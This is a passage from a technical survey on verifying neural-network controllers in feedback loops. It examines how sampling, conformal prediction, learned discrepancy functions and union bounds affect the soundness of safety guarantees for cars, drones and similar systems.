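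Later tools choose their cuts by other means. The method in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) works backwards from a target set to the states that could lead there, and cuts according to a rough estimate of those states. CLIPPER, from Akinwande and colleagues, uses gradients to predict which cut will tighten the bound most. It also cuts the sets of states at later time steps. Compared with cutting only the initial set into the same number of pieces, this made the final set 27% smaller on one benchmark and 40% smaller on another. A poor prediction cannot make CLIPPER unsound, because every trajectory in a piece also lies in at least one of the smaller pieces cut from it.

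Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, came close to a machine-checked version of the replacement test. They studied VERAPAK, which verifies networks on their own rather than in a loop, and modelled its partitioning engine in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Their model replaces the tools that search for counterexamples and verify each region with an arbitrary choice between "safe", "unsafe" and "unknown", so the proof about partitioning holds for any sequence of answers. The verifier itself must still be sound, but the counterexample search can propose any points in the region, because VERAPAK runs the network on each one before counting it as a counterexample.

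### Guess-and-check certificates

Samples can also suggest the proof itself. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state such that B ≤ 0 on the initial set, B > 0 on the unsafe set, and B decreases along the system's motion wherever B = 0. Then a trajectory that starts with B ≤ 0 can never reach the unsafe set.

For example, suppose a cart moves continuously with velocity −0.5x, starts in [−1, 1] and must stay within a distance of 2 from the origin. The function B(x) = x² − 2 is at most −1 on the initial set and at least 2 on the unsafe set. Where B(x) = 0, x² = 2 and B changes at the rate 2x · (−0.5x) = −2, so B is a valid certificate.

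Finding such a function is often harder than checking it. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, separated the two tasks for a car controlled by a network to follow a straight path. They simulated the car from random states and used a linear program to fit a quadratic function W that decreased along the simulated traces. dReal, a solver for formulas over the real numbers, then searched the whole region between the initial and unsafe sets for a state where W fails to decrease. If it found one, they simulated the car from that state, added the trace to the data and fitted W again. Otherwise, they looked for a level ℓ at which the ellipse W ≤ ℓ contains the initial set and misses the unsafe set, and dReal checked both properties. The certificate is B = W − ℓ.

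The networks tested had one hidden layer of 10 to 1,000 neurons. On average, finding W took one to three rounds, and the whole procedure took 0.5 to 12.5 minutes.

If the coefficients in W were arbitrary, dReal would either find a violation or, by luck, confirm a valid certificate. For the same reason, the proof is not affected if MATLAB, which ran the simulations, computes exponentials slightly differently from dReal. Tuncali and colleagues use the MATLAB model only to generate guesses, and assume that the deployed controller matches the formulas in dReal. The solver's approximations don't make the proof unsound either, because if dReal reports that a formula has no solution, there is none. A solution it does report may only nearly satisfy the formula.

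*Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) uses a neural network as the certificate. When the solver finds a counterexample, the method samples random points near it, moves them in the direction that increases the violation, and trains the network on them. These points help the network learn, but the guarantee depends on the solver.

Samples can suggest linear bounds in the same way. An engineer might fit a slope a to sampled outputs of the toy network, then ask a sound tool for an offset b such that ax − b ≤ π(x) ≤ ax + b on [−1, 1]. The smallest valid offset is |a + 0.5|. A slope of −0.5 gives b = 0, while a slope of 3 gives b = 3.5, and the resulting bounds are valid but too loose to be useful. Akinwande and colleagues prove that the bounds in CLIPPER are valid for any slope, because the tool computes the offset to fit. If the engineer instead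 sets b to the largest error in the sample, the bound fails the replacement test.

A pipeline can fail even when its solver checks every state. In *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026), the system's equations are unknown, so the solver checks the certificate against a model built from one recorded trajectory. If the numbers in that model were arbitrary, the solver could certify the wrong system.

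This need not make the result statistical. If the engineers know that the next state is cx for some constant c, a single noise-free step from 1 to 0.5 shows that c = 0.5. For its own model, the paper requires a trajectory varied enough to satisfy a rank condition. The result then depends on the assumed form of the equations, which one trajectory cannot establish.

### Falsification

Falsification is the search for a trajectory that disproves safety. One real crash is enough to do this without any statistics, so it doesn't matter how the engineers find it. They can use optimisation or start from a position they already distrust.

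In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) combined falsification with proof for a car that brakes in front of an obstacle. The controller reads camera images, and a generative network stands in for the camera. They divided the initial distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and sampled 5,000 starting points in each. If a run ended in a collision, they recomputed it in higher precision, and if that confirmed the collision, they marked the whole cell as unsafe. They counted every other cell as "unresolved" until a set computation proved it safe.

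In the grayscale version, simulation found collisions in 3,464 cells, and set computations proved the other 6,536 safe. Simulation had therefore found every unsafe cell, but proving this took 1,043 GPU-hours. In the colour version, 1,825 cells without a known collision remain unresolved, nearly all because the procedure has not reached them yet.

Recomputing a crash matters because small errors can grow. The braking benchmark has 238 steps. Suppose each step enlarges the existing error by at most 10% and adds a new error of at most e. The final error is then at most e(1.1²³⁸ − 1)/0.1, or about 7 × 10¹⁰ e. In single precision, where e is roughly 10⁻⁷, this bound is about 7,000, which is useless. In double precision, where e is roughly 10⁻¹⁶, it is about 0.000007. A simulated crash is a proof if the trajectory goes deeper into the unsafe set than the error bound.

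Rounding can also undermine a proof of safety. The set computations in the braking study run in single precision, and Akinwande and colleagues do not claim soundness against rounding errors in the software that computes the bounds. Both verdicts depend on the generative network. A confirmed collision may require an image that no real camera would produce, so it does not prove that the real car is unsafe.

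### Hidden dependencies on samples

Samples can enter a proof through a seemingly technical setting, such as the range of a variable. If a ReLU's input is always positive, a tool can replace the ReLU with the line y = x. But if the only evidence for this is simulations in which the input stayed between 0.2 and 0.9, the replacement may be wrong outside that range. For an input of −0.3, the ReLU gives 0, while the line gives −0.3. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) deliberately uses sampled ranges and attaches a confidence level to the result.

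The same problem can go unnoticed in the region that a solver searches. Tuncali and colleagues derived their search region from the initial and unsafe sets. If they had bounded it by the extremes of their simulated traces, dReal would not have checked any states beyond those extremes.

"No counterexample found" is also ambiguous. It means that none exists if a sound solver has searched exhaustively, but only that the search did not find one if it used random sampling or gradients, or if the solver timed out. If a guess-and-check pipeline accepts a certificate after such an incomplete search, its verdict depends on which parts of the space the search covered.

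A Lipschitz constant fitted to data is usually too small, because the steepest slope between sampled points cannot exceed the true constant and may be far below it. For the flawed toy network, samples that miss the spike give a constant of 0.5. Xiang and colleagues instead derive a valid constant from the network by multiplying the norms of its weight matrices and the Lipschitz constants of its activation functions. For the intact toy network, this gives 1, twice the true value, but the large weights that produce a spike would increase it. Discrepancy functions learned from trajectories can also be too small.

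A pipeline may also drop a region because no sample reached it. Xiang and colleagues' printed pseudocode has a related gap. It removes a cell from the list and checks whether the cell's outputs extend beyond the sampled range. If they do and the cell is too small to split, the algorithm stops and returns the outputs of the accepted cells and the cells still on the list, but not those of the cell it just removed. If the size limit is larger than the initial set, that cell can be the whole set, and the algorithm returns an empty result that would make any network look safe. Adding the removed cell's outputs to the result before stopping closes the gap. The version by Everett and colleagues does not have this problem.

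Davis and colleagues warn that a dropped region silently invalidates a verifier's guarantee. Their proof addresses this for exact arithmetic, but VERAPAK is a Python program that rounds numbers. In double precision, their printed rule for cutting [0, 1] into ten slices ends one slice at 0.6 and starts the next at 0.6000000000000001. That gap is too narrow to contain another double-precision number, but it shows how the program can depart from the proof. They therefore also run the program on automatically generated inputs and check its output against the properties they proved. These tests look for counterexamples in only a sample of inputs, so they can reveal a bug but cannot prove that the program has none.

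## When samples supply a premise of the proof

Some pipelines fail the replacement test by design. They rest on a theorem of the form "if the premise holds, the system is safe", and they estimate the premise from simulated trajectories. Such a theorem gives conditional soundness, meaning that the set computation adds no errors of its own but its verdict depends on the accuracy of the estimates. The pipeline's claim then depends on whether the data support the premise as the theorem states it. In DryVR, a tool from 2017, the data support only a weaker statement. Later methods widen a surrogate's tube by a conformal bound. Their premise concerns only one new trajectory, and calibration data can support it.

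### Learning a discrepancy function

Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *DRYVR*, set out to verify car features such as emergency braking and automatic overtaking. The rules for switching between modes, such as cruising and braking, are usually short and readable. The vehicle's motion within a mode comes from a large simulation model that is nearly impossible to write down as equations. DryVR therefore treats each mode as a black box that it can start from any state, and learns a discrepancy function for it of the form

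|x − x′| · K · e^(γt),

where x and x′ are two initial states, t is the time, and K and γ are constants. The function is correct if no two trajectories in the mode are ever farther apart than this. Dividing by the initial distance and taking logarithms turns the condition into

ln(distance at time t / distance at time 0) ≤ γt + ln K.

Each pair of simulated trajectories yields one point per time step, with time on the horizontal axis and the logarithm on the vertical axis. A correct discrepancy function corresponds to a straight line with no points above it. A linear program finds such a line for the sampled points and keeps it low at the end of the horizon, because a high line would make the computed tube too wide.

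The toy cart halves its distance from zero at every step, so the distance between two of its trajectories halves too. All points lie on a line through the origin with slope ln 0.5, so K = 1 and γ = −0.69.

To verify a mode, DryVR covers the initial set with small balls and simulates one trajectory from the centre of each. It then surrounds the simulated state at time t with a ball of radius r · K · e^(γt), where r is the radius of the initial ball. If all the inflated trajectories avoid the unsafe set, DryVR returns "safe". If part of one lies wholly inside the unsafe set, it returns "unsafe". Otherwise it splits the initial balls and tries again. Four balls of radius 0.25 cover the toy cart's initial set, [−1, 1]. After one step, their inflated trajectories exactly fill the true reachable set, [−0.5, 0.5].

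Fan and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 states that both verdicts are true if every learned function is a correct discrepancy function for its mode.

### How many samples the learned line needs

Fan and colleagues also give a sample bound. If the tool draws m random points with

m ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ),

then with probability at least 1−δ, less than a fraction ε of all points, weighted by the sampling distribution, lies above the learned line. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this requires 300 points.

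The proof applies the zero-failure rule to the region above the line, but that rule works only for a region fixed before sampling. Here the linear program computes the line from the sampled points so that none lies above it.

A line has two adjustable parameters, and Dietrich and colleagues quote a theorem from scenario optimisation that allows for them. With two parameters and no discarded samples, the condition becomes

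(1−ε)^m + mε(1−ε)^(m−1) ≤ δ.

For 300 points and ε = 0.01, the left-hand side is about 0.20, so the chance of a bad line can be 20% rather than 5%. Reducing it to 5% requires 473 points.

Dependence between the points is a bigger problem. Fan and colleagues report that 10 to 20 simulated traces are enough in practice. Twenty traces form 190 pairs, which give 19,000 to 1.9 million points at 100 to 10,000 time points per trace. But at most ten of those pairs can be chosen without reusing a trace. For a line fitted to ten independent pairs, the corrected formula gives an upper bound of 39% on the share of pairs where the line fails, at 95% confidence.

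The better evidence for the learned functions is a test on 1,000 fresh traces per mode. The functions were correct at 96% of the test points when learned from more than 10 traces, and at over 99.9% when learned from more than 20. These are percentages of time points, so if each trace has 1,000 of them, an error rate of 0.1% could still mean one violation in every pair of traces.

### What the learned function says about safety

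Learning guarantees the premise for all but a fraction ε of pairs, but the theorem requires it for all of them. The guarantee therefore does not imply that the "safe" verdict holds for all but a fraction ε of initial states. In *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning*, Fan, Qi and Mitra (2017) state the sample bound roughly as a bound on the fraction of the initial set where the learned function does not work.

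This does not follow, because DryVR's tube relies only on pairs of a ball's centre and another state in that ball. Such close pairs are rare in a random sample. If a four-dimensional initial set is cut into ten slices along each dimension, two random states share a cell with probability 1/10,000. A function that was wrong for every pair that shares a cell could still be right for 99.99% of all pairs.

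Close pairs are also the most likely to violate the bound K. Suppose a controller brakes on one side of a threshold and not on the other. Two trajectories that start very close together, on opposite sides, are soon many metres apart. The ratio of their later distance to their starting distance grows without limit as the starting points approach each other, so no K is large enough.

Both results can be true while the verdict is false, as with the flawed toy cart, which leaves the rail from positions between 0.900 and 0.901. About 0.1% of random pairs include a position in that band. If the training traces miss the band, DryVR learns K = 1 and γ = −0.69, values that are correct for 99.9% of pairs, and reports "safe" for the whole initial set.

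The two results support a conditional safety claim, that the system is safe if the learned functions are correct for every pair, along with a confidence that they are correct for most pairs. The holdout method would give engineers a two-layer claim about the computed tube, whether or not the discrepancy function is correct.

Anything computed from the tubes depends on the same condition. Fan, Qi and Mitra estimated the risk of a rear-end collision between two cars travelling at 30 metres per second. They divided the possible gaps (40 to 50 metres) and reaction times (0.7 to 2.4 seconds) into 170 rectangles, and used DryVR to bound the collision speed in each. The highest bound they mention is 17.5 metres per second. Weighting each bound by the probability of its rectangle gave an expected worst-case speed of 2.86 metres per second. That figure is an upper bound only if the learned functions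 are correct in all 170 rectangles.

### After a switch of mode

When a car switches from cruising to braking, it starts braking in states from which DryVR has not yet sampled braking trajectories. DryVR takes the slice of the cruising tube in the switching interval as the initial set for braking. It then simulates braking from random states in the slice and learns a new discrepancy function.

The slice is an over-approximation, so real cars may reach only a small part of it. If it is ten times too wide in each of four variables, the states that cars reach fill 1/10,000 of its volume. A braking function that is wrong for only 0.01% of the sampled region could then be wrong everywhere a car arrives. The ε for the braking mode applies to the states that DryVR sampled, and it can't be converted into a fraction of the original initial states. If the cruising function was too small, a car may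 also arrive outside the slice, where no samples support the braking function.

Fan and colleagues go further and prove safety for unlimited switching. By their theorem, if a cycle of modes ends inside the set where it began, repeating the cycle reaches no new states. For an engine controller, DryVR's estimate of the air–fuel ratio was 14.68 to 14.71 at the start of such a cycle and 14.69 to 14.70 at the end, and the other variables also ended within their starting ranges. The inference is valid, but its premise is learned, so a claim about arbitrarily many switches rests on functions fitted to finitely many simulations.

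### Inflating a surrogate's tube

The second design asks less of the data. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, proceed as follows:

1. Simulate trajectories and train a surrogate network that predicts the whole trajectory from the initial state.
2. Use a sound tool to compute the surrogate's tube for every state in the initial set.
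3. Simulate a fresh calibration sample. Give each run a single score R, its largest prediction error over all state variables and time steps, after multiplying each error by a fixed weight w_j. The weights put metres and radians on a common scale.
4. Use split conformal prediction to find a bound q that the next score stays within with probability at least 1−α.
5. Widen the surrogate's tube by q/w_j in each variable at each time step.

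The method relies on the lemma that a fresh trajectory lies inside the widened tube at every time step with probability at least 1−α. To prove it, we assume that the fresh run's score R is at most q. Then every component of the real trajectory is within q/w_j of the surrogate's prediction. The prediction lies in the surrogate's tube because that tube covers every initial state, so the real trajectory lies in the widened tube. The real trajectory can leave the widened tube only if R > q, which has probability at most α.

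The lemma covers every initial state only for the surrogate. For the real system, the guarantee is marginal. If the widened tube avoids the unsafe set, one fresh run from the sampling distribution is safe with probability at least 1−α.

A poor surrogate does not lower the probability in the guarantee, provided the engineers finalize it before calibration and new runs come from the calibration distribution. It only produces large scores and a wide tube. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees* (2026) objects that the coverage of surrogate methods degrades with model error, and learns the distribution of states directly instead, but the objection does not hold under these two conditions.

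Using a single score per run greatly reduces the number of calibration runs needed. An earlier version of the method calibrated every variable at every time step separately and added up the permitted error probabilities. For a drone with 12 state variables and 100 time steps, Hashemi and colleagues calculate that this version would have needed at least 24 million calibration runs for a 99.99% guarantee. The single score needs about 10,000. *JEPA-Shield* (2026), a planner that relies on a learned model of its surroundings, also uses a single score to cover all time steps at once.

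### Results on drones and engines

Hashemi and colleagues trained a surrogate for a drone controlled by a neural network, using 40,000 trajectories. Training took about two hours, and computing the surrogate's tube took 160 seconds. They used 20,000 calibration runs and a 99.99% guarantee. All 10,000 test trajectories stayed inside the widened tube, and the bound on the score held in 99.99% of 300,000 runs.

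Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is marginal, but argue that 10,000 calibration runs make it tight, because the variance of the realised coverage is at most 0.000025, a standard deviation of at most 0.005. This is reassuring when the permitted error is 5%, but it is fifty times the error permitted at 99.99% coverage. For the drone, the conformal bound is the second-largest of the 20,000 scores, and its realised coverage falls below 99.99% in about 41% of calibration samples. Using the largest of roughly 30,000 scores would cut this to 5%.

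*PCA-DDReach* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2025) makes the tubes narrower and the horizons longer. It replaces one large surrogate for the whole trajectory with small networks that each predict a segment, often a single time step, directly from the initial state. It also uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the errors vary, then rotates and shifts the box of errors to fit them. Because the training data determine these directions, the calibration sample has to be fresh.

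With these changes they computed a 99.99% tube for a drone over 4,501 time steps and a 95% tube for a 27-dimensional engine and drivetrain model over 4,000 time steps. Their results table lists sample sizes and running times, which show that the method scales, but it includes no measurement of how often trajectories stayed inside the tubes.

### When deployment differs from the simulator

The lemma applies only if the fresh run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs. A simulator rarely matches the real system that well, so Hashemi and colleagues assume that the real distribution lies within an f-divergence ball around the simulated one. An f-divergence is the average, under the simulator, of a convex function f of the ratio between the real and simulated probability densities. Because f(1) = 0, identical distributions have divergence zero. The ball of radius τ contains all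 distributions whose divergence from the simulated one is at most τ.

Choosing f(z) = ½|z − 1| gives the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If a score stays below q in 95% of simulated runs and the total variation is at most 0.05, it stays below q in at least 90% of real runs. To keep an error rate α in deployment, the engineers must therefore calibrate at a stricter rate of about α − τ. With m calibration runs, the formula is

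adjusted rate = 1 − (1 + 1/m)(1 − α + τ).

For α = 0.10, τ = 0.05 and 1,000 runs, the adjusted rate is about 0.049. The engineers then use the 952nd smallest score instead of the 901st.

Once τ reaches α, there is no guarantee. If the total variation is 0.10, a tenth of the real system's runs can be arbitrarily bad, and no finite bound then covers 90% of all runs. With 1,000 runs, the rounding in the formula already makes the bound infinite at a shift just above 0.098.

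A radius means little without the divergence it is measured in. Under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where f(z) = z ln z, a radius of 0.05 allows 95% coverage to drop to about 87% rather than 90%.

Hashemi and colleagues tested the correction by making the noise stronger in the "real" system than in the simulator. They used the drone and a time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator, an unstable system with two state variables.

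| System | Assumed shift | Guaranteed coverage | Runs within the score bound, corrected / uncorrected | Runs inside the tube, corrected / uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 0.15 | 80% | 88.6% / 70.9% | 100% / 100% |
| Drone | 0.25 | 70% | 80.5% / 49.6% | 100% / 100% |
| Oscillator | 0.225 | 77% | 95.9% / 55.7% | 95.9% / 56.5% |

Without the correction, the score bound missed its target in all three cases. The drone's tube didn't reveal this, because the approximate set computation had left so much slack that every test run stayed inside. The oscillator had a tiny initial set and its surrogate's tube was computed exactly, so there was little slack to hide the failure.

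Obtaining τ is the harder problem. In these experiments, Hashemi and colleagues estimated the shift by comparing 300,000 simulated and "real" trajectories. They compared only the distributions of the scores, which is enough because the scores cannot differ more in total variation than the trajectories they come from. But anyone who has 300,000 real runs can calibrate on them directly, without τ. A user with no real runs must assume a value for τ, and the stated probability then holds only if that assumption is true.

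*When Environments Shift* (2026), which covers planning among other road users, also treats the deployment distribution as unknown. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* avoids the problem by drawing its test states from the deployment distribution, which is better when possible.

Total variation also does not depend on how far apart two outcomes are. The braking cart rolls exactly 0.02 metres past the surrogate's stopping point from 99.88% of its starting positions. If worn brakes add one millimetre to every deviation, the old and new distributions have almost no values in common. Their total variation is above 0.99, so the method gives no guarantee, even though widening the tube by a millimetre would solve the problem. The Wasserstein distance, which *When Environments Shift* lists as an alternative, measures how far probability has to move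 and would be one millimetre here.

A shift can also arise within the state space, when a controller steers the system into states where the model's errors are different. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) needs a bound on the model's error throughout a tube around the planned path. It lowers the coverage by several total-variation terms and a term that grows with the tube's width. Its theorem bounds the probability that the error bound holds at each state in the tube separately, but the method needs the bound to hold at all of them at once.

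### Choosing a score that the shift barely affects

In *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fit a linear model to recorded trajectories and calibrate its prediction error given the inputs that the controller applied. The sound part of the method then propagates all permitted initial states and all permitted inputs through the model. The calibrated error consists of noise, which does not depend on the controller, plus the effect of the model's inaccuracy.

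Their guarantee is also a two-layer claim. With 100 calibration runs, they take the second-largest score, whereas the marginal rule would take the fifth-largest. In 1,000 repetitions, the bound's realised coverage fell below 95% in 3.7% of calibration samples, compared with 44.2% for the marginal rule. This choice increased the volume of the final set by 27%.

They then tested the sets on trajectories that started only at corners of the initial set, on a different controller, and on both changes combined. Their sets' coverage stayed above 99.9%. When they instead calibrated how far the states strayed from the model's computed sets, coverage fell from 98.2% to 62.1% for the corner states and to 66.7% for the combined change. A box fitted directly to the observed states had only 11.3% coverage in the combined case. Those sets had only about a sixth of the volume, because they were fitted to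 the calibration trajectories.

The good results depend on the linear model being accurate, which the calibration does not prove. Let ρ bound the effect of the model's inaccuracy on the score, for all initial states and inputs in the permitted sets. Huang and colleagues show that, for a linear system, adding 2ρ to the calibrated threshold makes the guarantee valid for every initial distribution and every controller within those sets, as long as the noise stays the same. An initial distribution may put all its weight on a single state, so the guarantee would hold from each initial state, and only the noise and the calibration sample would be random. They leave finding such a ρ from data to future work.

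## How confidence levels combine with sound implications

A pipeline that infers a premise from data produces a probability that the premise is true and a proof that the premise implies safety. Combining them requires only elementary probability, but it is easy to overstate the result.

### One premise and one proof

Suppose a sound tool proves that a loop is safe if a premise A is true. A typical premise is "the model's error never exceeds the bound computed from the sample", so its truth depends on the draw. If A is false with probability at most β, then

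P("safe" and the loop is unsafe) ≤ P(A is false) ≤ β.

If A is true, the loop is safe, so a false "safe" can occur only when A is false. With β = 0.001, the chance of a false "safe" is at most 0.1%, however long the tool's proof is. The sound step neither increases nor reduces the uncertainty about A.

The actual chance may be lower than β, because a loop can be safe even if the premise is false. Suppose the premise is that the braking cart rolls at most 0.03 metres past the surrogate's stopping point. If the cart rolls 0.05 metres past that point, the premise is false, but the cart still stops short of the wall.

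### Implications that work state by state

In a two-layer claim, the premise is true for most initial states, not all. This is enough only if the proof treats each initial state separately. If the premise at an initial state x, written A(x), implies safety from x whatever happens elsewhere, then A(x) is false at every unsafe initial state. So if A(x) is true for 99% of initial states, at most 1% are unsafe.

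Widening a surrogate's tube by a conformal bound works this way, because the proof by Hashemi and colleagues follows one trajectory at a time.

Other proofs need the premise to hold at every state. Suppose the toy cart halves its distance from the middle of the rail at each step, except that it jumps past 2 from any position within 0.01 of the middle. The premise "the next position is half the present one" is true for 99% of the positions in [−1, 1], and the cart would be safe if it were true for all of them. But the halving brings every trajectory within 0.01 of the middle in at most seven steps, so the cart crashes from every initial position.

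The proof for this cart uses the premise at each position along the way, but a sample of single steps doesn't show how often trajectories visit the bad 1%. Barrier certificates have the same weakness, since a small gap in the barrier may be where the trajectories go. The engineers can repair the argument by making the premise about whole trajectories ("from x, the cart halves its distance at every step") and sampling whole trajectories, which would reveal this cart's fault on the first run.

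A premise that holds at all states at once, with probability at least 1−β over the samples, supports either kind of proof.

### Several premises

A proof may need several premises, A₁ to A_k, where each Aᵢ is false with probability at most βᵢ. By the union bound, the probability that at least one premise is false is at most β₁ + … + β_k, however the premises depend on each other. This is because adding the premises' individual probabilities of being false counts every sample draw with a false premise at least once.

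Suppose engineers split the initial set into 64 regions and want to show, with 99.9% confidence for all the regions together, that at most 1% of each region is unsafe. Dividing the permitted failure probability of 0.001 equally gives each region 0.001/64. Under the zero-failure rule, each region then needs 1,102 clean runs, compared with 688 if there were only one region. The number of runs per region rises by only 60%, but the total rises to 70,528.

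With 688 runs spread over the whole set, the unsafe 1% could all lie in one region and fill 64% of it. The extra runs support a separate claim for each region, which rules this out. This matters if the deployed system usually starts in the same region.

Multiplying the 64 confidence levels instead of adding the failure probabilities requires independent samples. Here it does not reduce the number of runs, because each region still needs 1,102. If premises share a sample, multiplying can overstate the confidence that all of them are true. For example, multiplying two 90% confidence levels gives 81%, but if each premise fails in 10% of draws and they never fail in the same draw, both are true in only 80%.

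The permitted fractions ε combine differently from the failure probabilities β. When the premises concern separate regions, the overall unsafe fraction is a weighted average of the regions' fractions, so 1% in every region means 1% overall. When several premises concern the same initial state, their fractions add. For example, if a bound on a vehicle's motion fails for 0.5% of initial states and a bound on its camera error fails for another 0.5%, up to 1% of initial states may be unsafe.

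### Many time steps

The union bound weakens the overall guarantee when every time step has its own premise. If the error stays within its bound with probability 99% at each of 50 steps, the union bound guarantees only a 50% chance that it does so at all 50. This worst case occurs if each bad trajectory breaks the bound at just one step. If the errors were independent, the chance would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. It would be 99% if the same 1% of trajectories broke the bound at every step.

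With the union bound, a 99% guarantee for a whole 50-step trajectory requires a 99.98% guarantee at each step, which takes at least 4,999 calibration runs. Scoring each trajectory by its largest error covers all 50 steps with one bound and takes only 99 runs.

*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) leaves out this step. It bounds how far apart two trajectories of a racing drone can move when they start at nearby points. Each time step has a separate bound, which up to 10% of pairs may exceed. The theorem gives the same 10% for the whole trajectory, but the proof goes from the separate bounds to the joint one without a union bound. With a union bound, the 10% allowances would add up to more than 100% over the 30 time steps in the experiments, so the joint bound would guarantee nothing.

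More samples would repair the result. Their formula for the sample size is (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d), where d is the number of quantities fitted to the data. With ε = 0.1, β = 0.001 and d = 1, it gives the 158 pairs of trajectories they used. Fitting all 30 bounds in one problem makes d = 30 and requires 739 pairs. Setting the relative sizes of the 30 bounds in advance and fitting a single scaling factor would keep the number at about 158.

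A bound that holds only most of the time is weaker still. In *Reachability of Linear Uncertain Systems*, Ghosh and Duggirala (2021) fit a simple model to a linear system with uncertain parameters. They prove, roughly, that for most parameter values and most initial states, the model's error stays within a bound most of the time. If the exceptions are 1% each for parameter values, initial states and times, the bound may fail for about 3% of all combinations of the three. But it may also fail on every trajectory, because each one is allowed exceptions in time. In a ten-second run, 1% is a tenth of a second, which is long enough for a crash.

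### Failures among the verified states

Many pipelines verify part of the initial set and leave the rest undecided. A guarantee may then limit the chance that a random initial state is both verified and unsafe. Users who start the system only from verified states need a different number, the chance that a verified state is unsafe. If α bounds the first probability and v is the share of states that the pipeline verifies, then

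P(unsafe, given verified) = P(unsafe and verified) / v ≤ α/v.

If the guarantee allows α = 1% of all states to be unsafe and the pipeline verifies v = 5% of all states, up to 20% of the verified states may be unsafe, because all the allowed failures could be among them. If the pipeline verifies 1% of the states or less, every verified state could be unsafe, so the guarantee provides no assurance to anyone who stays among them.

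The theorem by Smith and colleagues limits the chance that a sampled pair is both verified and unsafe to 10%. If their verified region contained 20% of the sampled pairs, up to half of the pairs in that region could be unsafe without contradicting the theorem.

The simplest remedy is to hold the verified region fixed and then draw a fresh sample from inside it. By the zero-failure rule, 688 runs without a failure give 99.9% confidence that at most 1% of the region is unsafe, however small the region is. Smith and colleagues sample this way when they extend their verified region online, testing a small ball of states around a point on its edge.

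### Testing again after seeing the result

A confidence level applies to the whole procedure, including what the engineers would have done if the data had come out differently. For ε = 1% and 95% confidence, the zero-failure rule requires 299 clean runs. A loop with an unsafe fraction just above 1% has about a 5% chance of passing this test. If the engineers repeat a failed test with 299 new runs, up to five tests in all, the loop has a 22% chance of passing one of them.

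Adding runs to a disappointing sample has a similar effect. At 95% confidence, the binomial rule allows one failure in 473 runs. Suppose engineers see one failure in their first 299 runs, then add 174 more without a failure and report success. Each test is valid alone, but using both gives the loop two chances to pass, and a loop whose failure probability is exactly at the limit passes with a probability of about 7.6%.

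If the engineers know in advance how many tests they may run, they can divide β equally among them. If they don't, they can allow the i-th test a failure probability of β/(i(i+1)). These amounts never add up to more than β, however many tests they run. For ε = 1% and β = 0.1%, the first test then requires 757 clean runs and the tenth 1,156, so keeping the option to try again requires fairly few extra runs.

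The same applies to choosing among models. Engineers who calibrate ten surrogates on one sample and keep the one with the tightest bound should give each a failure probability of β/10. Alternatively, they can choose a surrogate using one sample and calibrate it on another. Hashemi and colleagues similarly adjusted the weights in their drone's score on 2,000 trajectories separate from the calibration sample.

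Some algorithms test repeatedly. Ghosh and Duggirala generate a candidate reachable set and test it on random samples. If it fails, they enlarge it and test again. They state the error probability for one test, so the error probability for a run with ten tests may be ten times as high.

Smith and colleagues shrink their ball of states whenever a sampled trajectory from it fails, then draw a new batch. They treat the last batch as a fresh test and leave a guarantee for the whole procedure to future work, but a union bound over the rounds already gives one. If more than 10% of a ball is unsafe, the probability that all 158 new trajectories from it are safe is below 0.9¹⁵⁸, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Even over 10,000 rounds, these probabilities sum to less than their β of 0.001, so the guarantee holds provided the algorithm returns no ball when the last round fails.

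### Monitoring the premises at run time

An assumption behind a proof may become false after deployment, for instance because a part jams. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes how to estimate, during operation, how likely the assumptions are to hold. Each assumption has its own monitor, which outputs a number between 0 and 1, and a composition function combines these numbers into one confidence level.

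They define a monitor's overconfidence as the largest amount by which its output exceeds the actual frequency of the event. If the assumptions hold in only 70% of the cases where the monitor outputs 0.9, its overconfidence is at least 0.2. They prove that a combined monitor is no more overconfident about safety than about the assumptions, because the system is safe whenever the assumptions hold. This result applies the rule for one premise and one proof at run time. All 18 of their measurements on combined monitors agree with the result.

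The simplest composition function multiplies the outputs, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Multiplying assumes that the assumptions are independent once the combined output is known. The union bound does not require independence and gives 0.9 + 0.8 − 1, or 0.7. Ruchkin and colleagues found that independence was approximately true in their case studies, and they consider the product conservative unless the assumptions fail for a common reason.

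Their theoretical bound on the product's overconfidence is much looser than it needs to be. It allows 0.25 even when both monitors are perfectly calibrated, which leads them to warn that low outputs may not be conservative. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, across all cases in which the product has the same value x, the two monitors' average outputs have a product of at least x. Under the paper's independence assumptions, this reduces the bound to e₁ + e₂ − e₁e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the monitors' largest calibration errors. For errors of 0.05 each, the bound falls from 0.30 to just under 0.10, and for perfectly calibrated monitors it is zero.

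Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. The first is an underpowered car that must gather speed in a valley and reach the top of a hill within 110 steps. The proof for the car assumes a suitable combination of starting position and sensor noise, and the gentler of two slopes. The second is an underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds. The proof for the vehicle assumes a suitable distance, a suitable heading and normal steering, but a fin jams in about a third of the runs. The researchers collected 2,002 runs of the car and 194 of the vehicle, with many predictions in each run.

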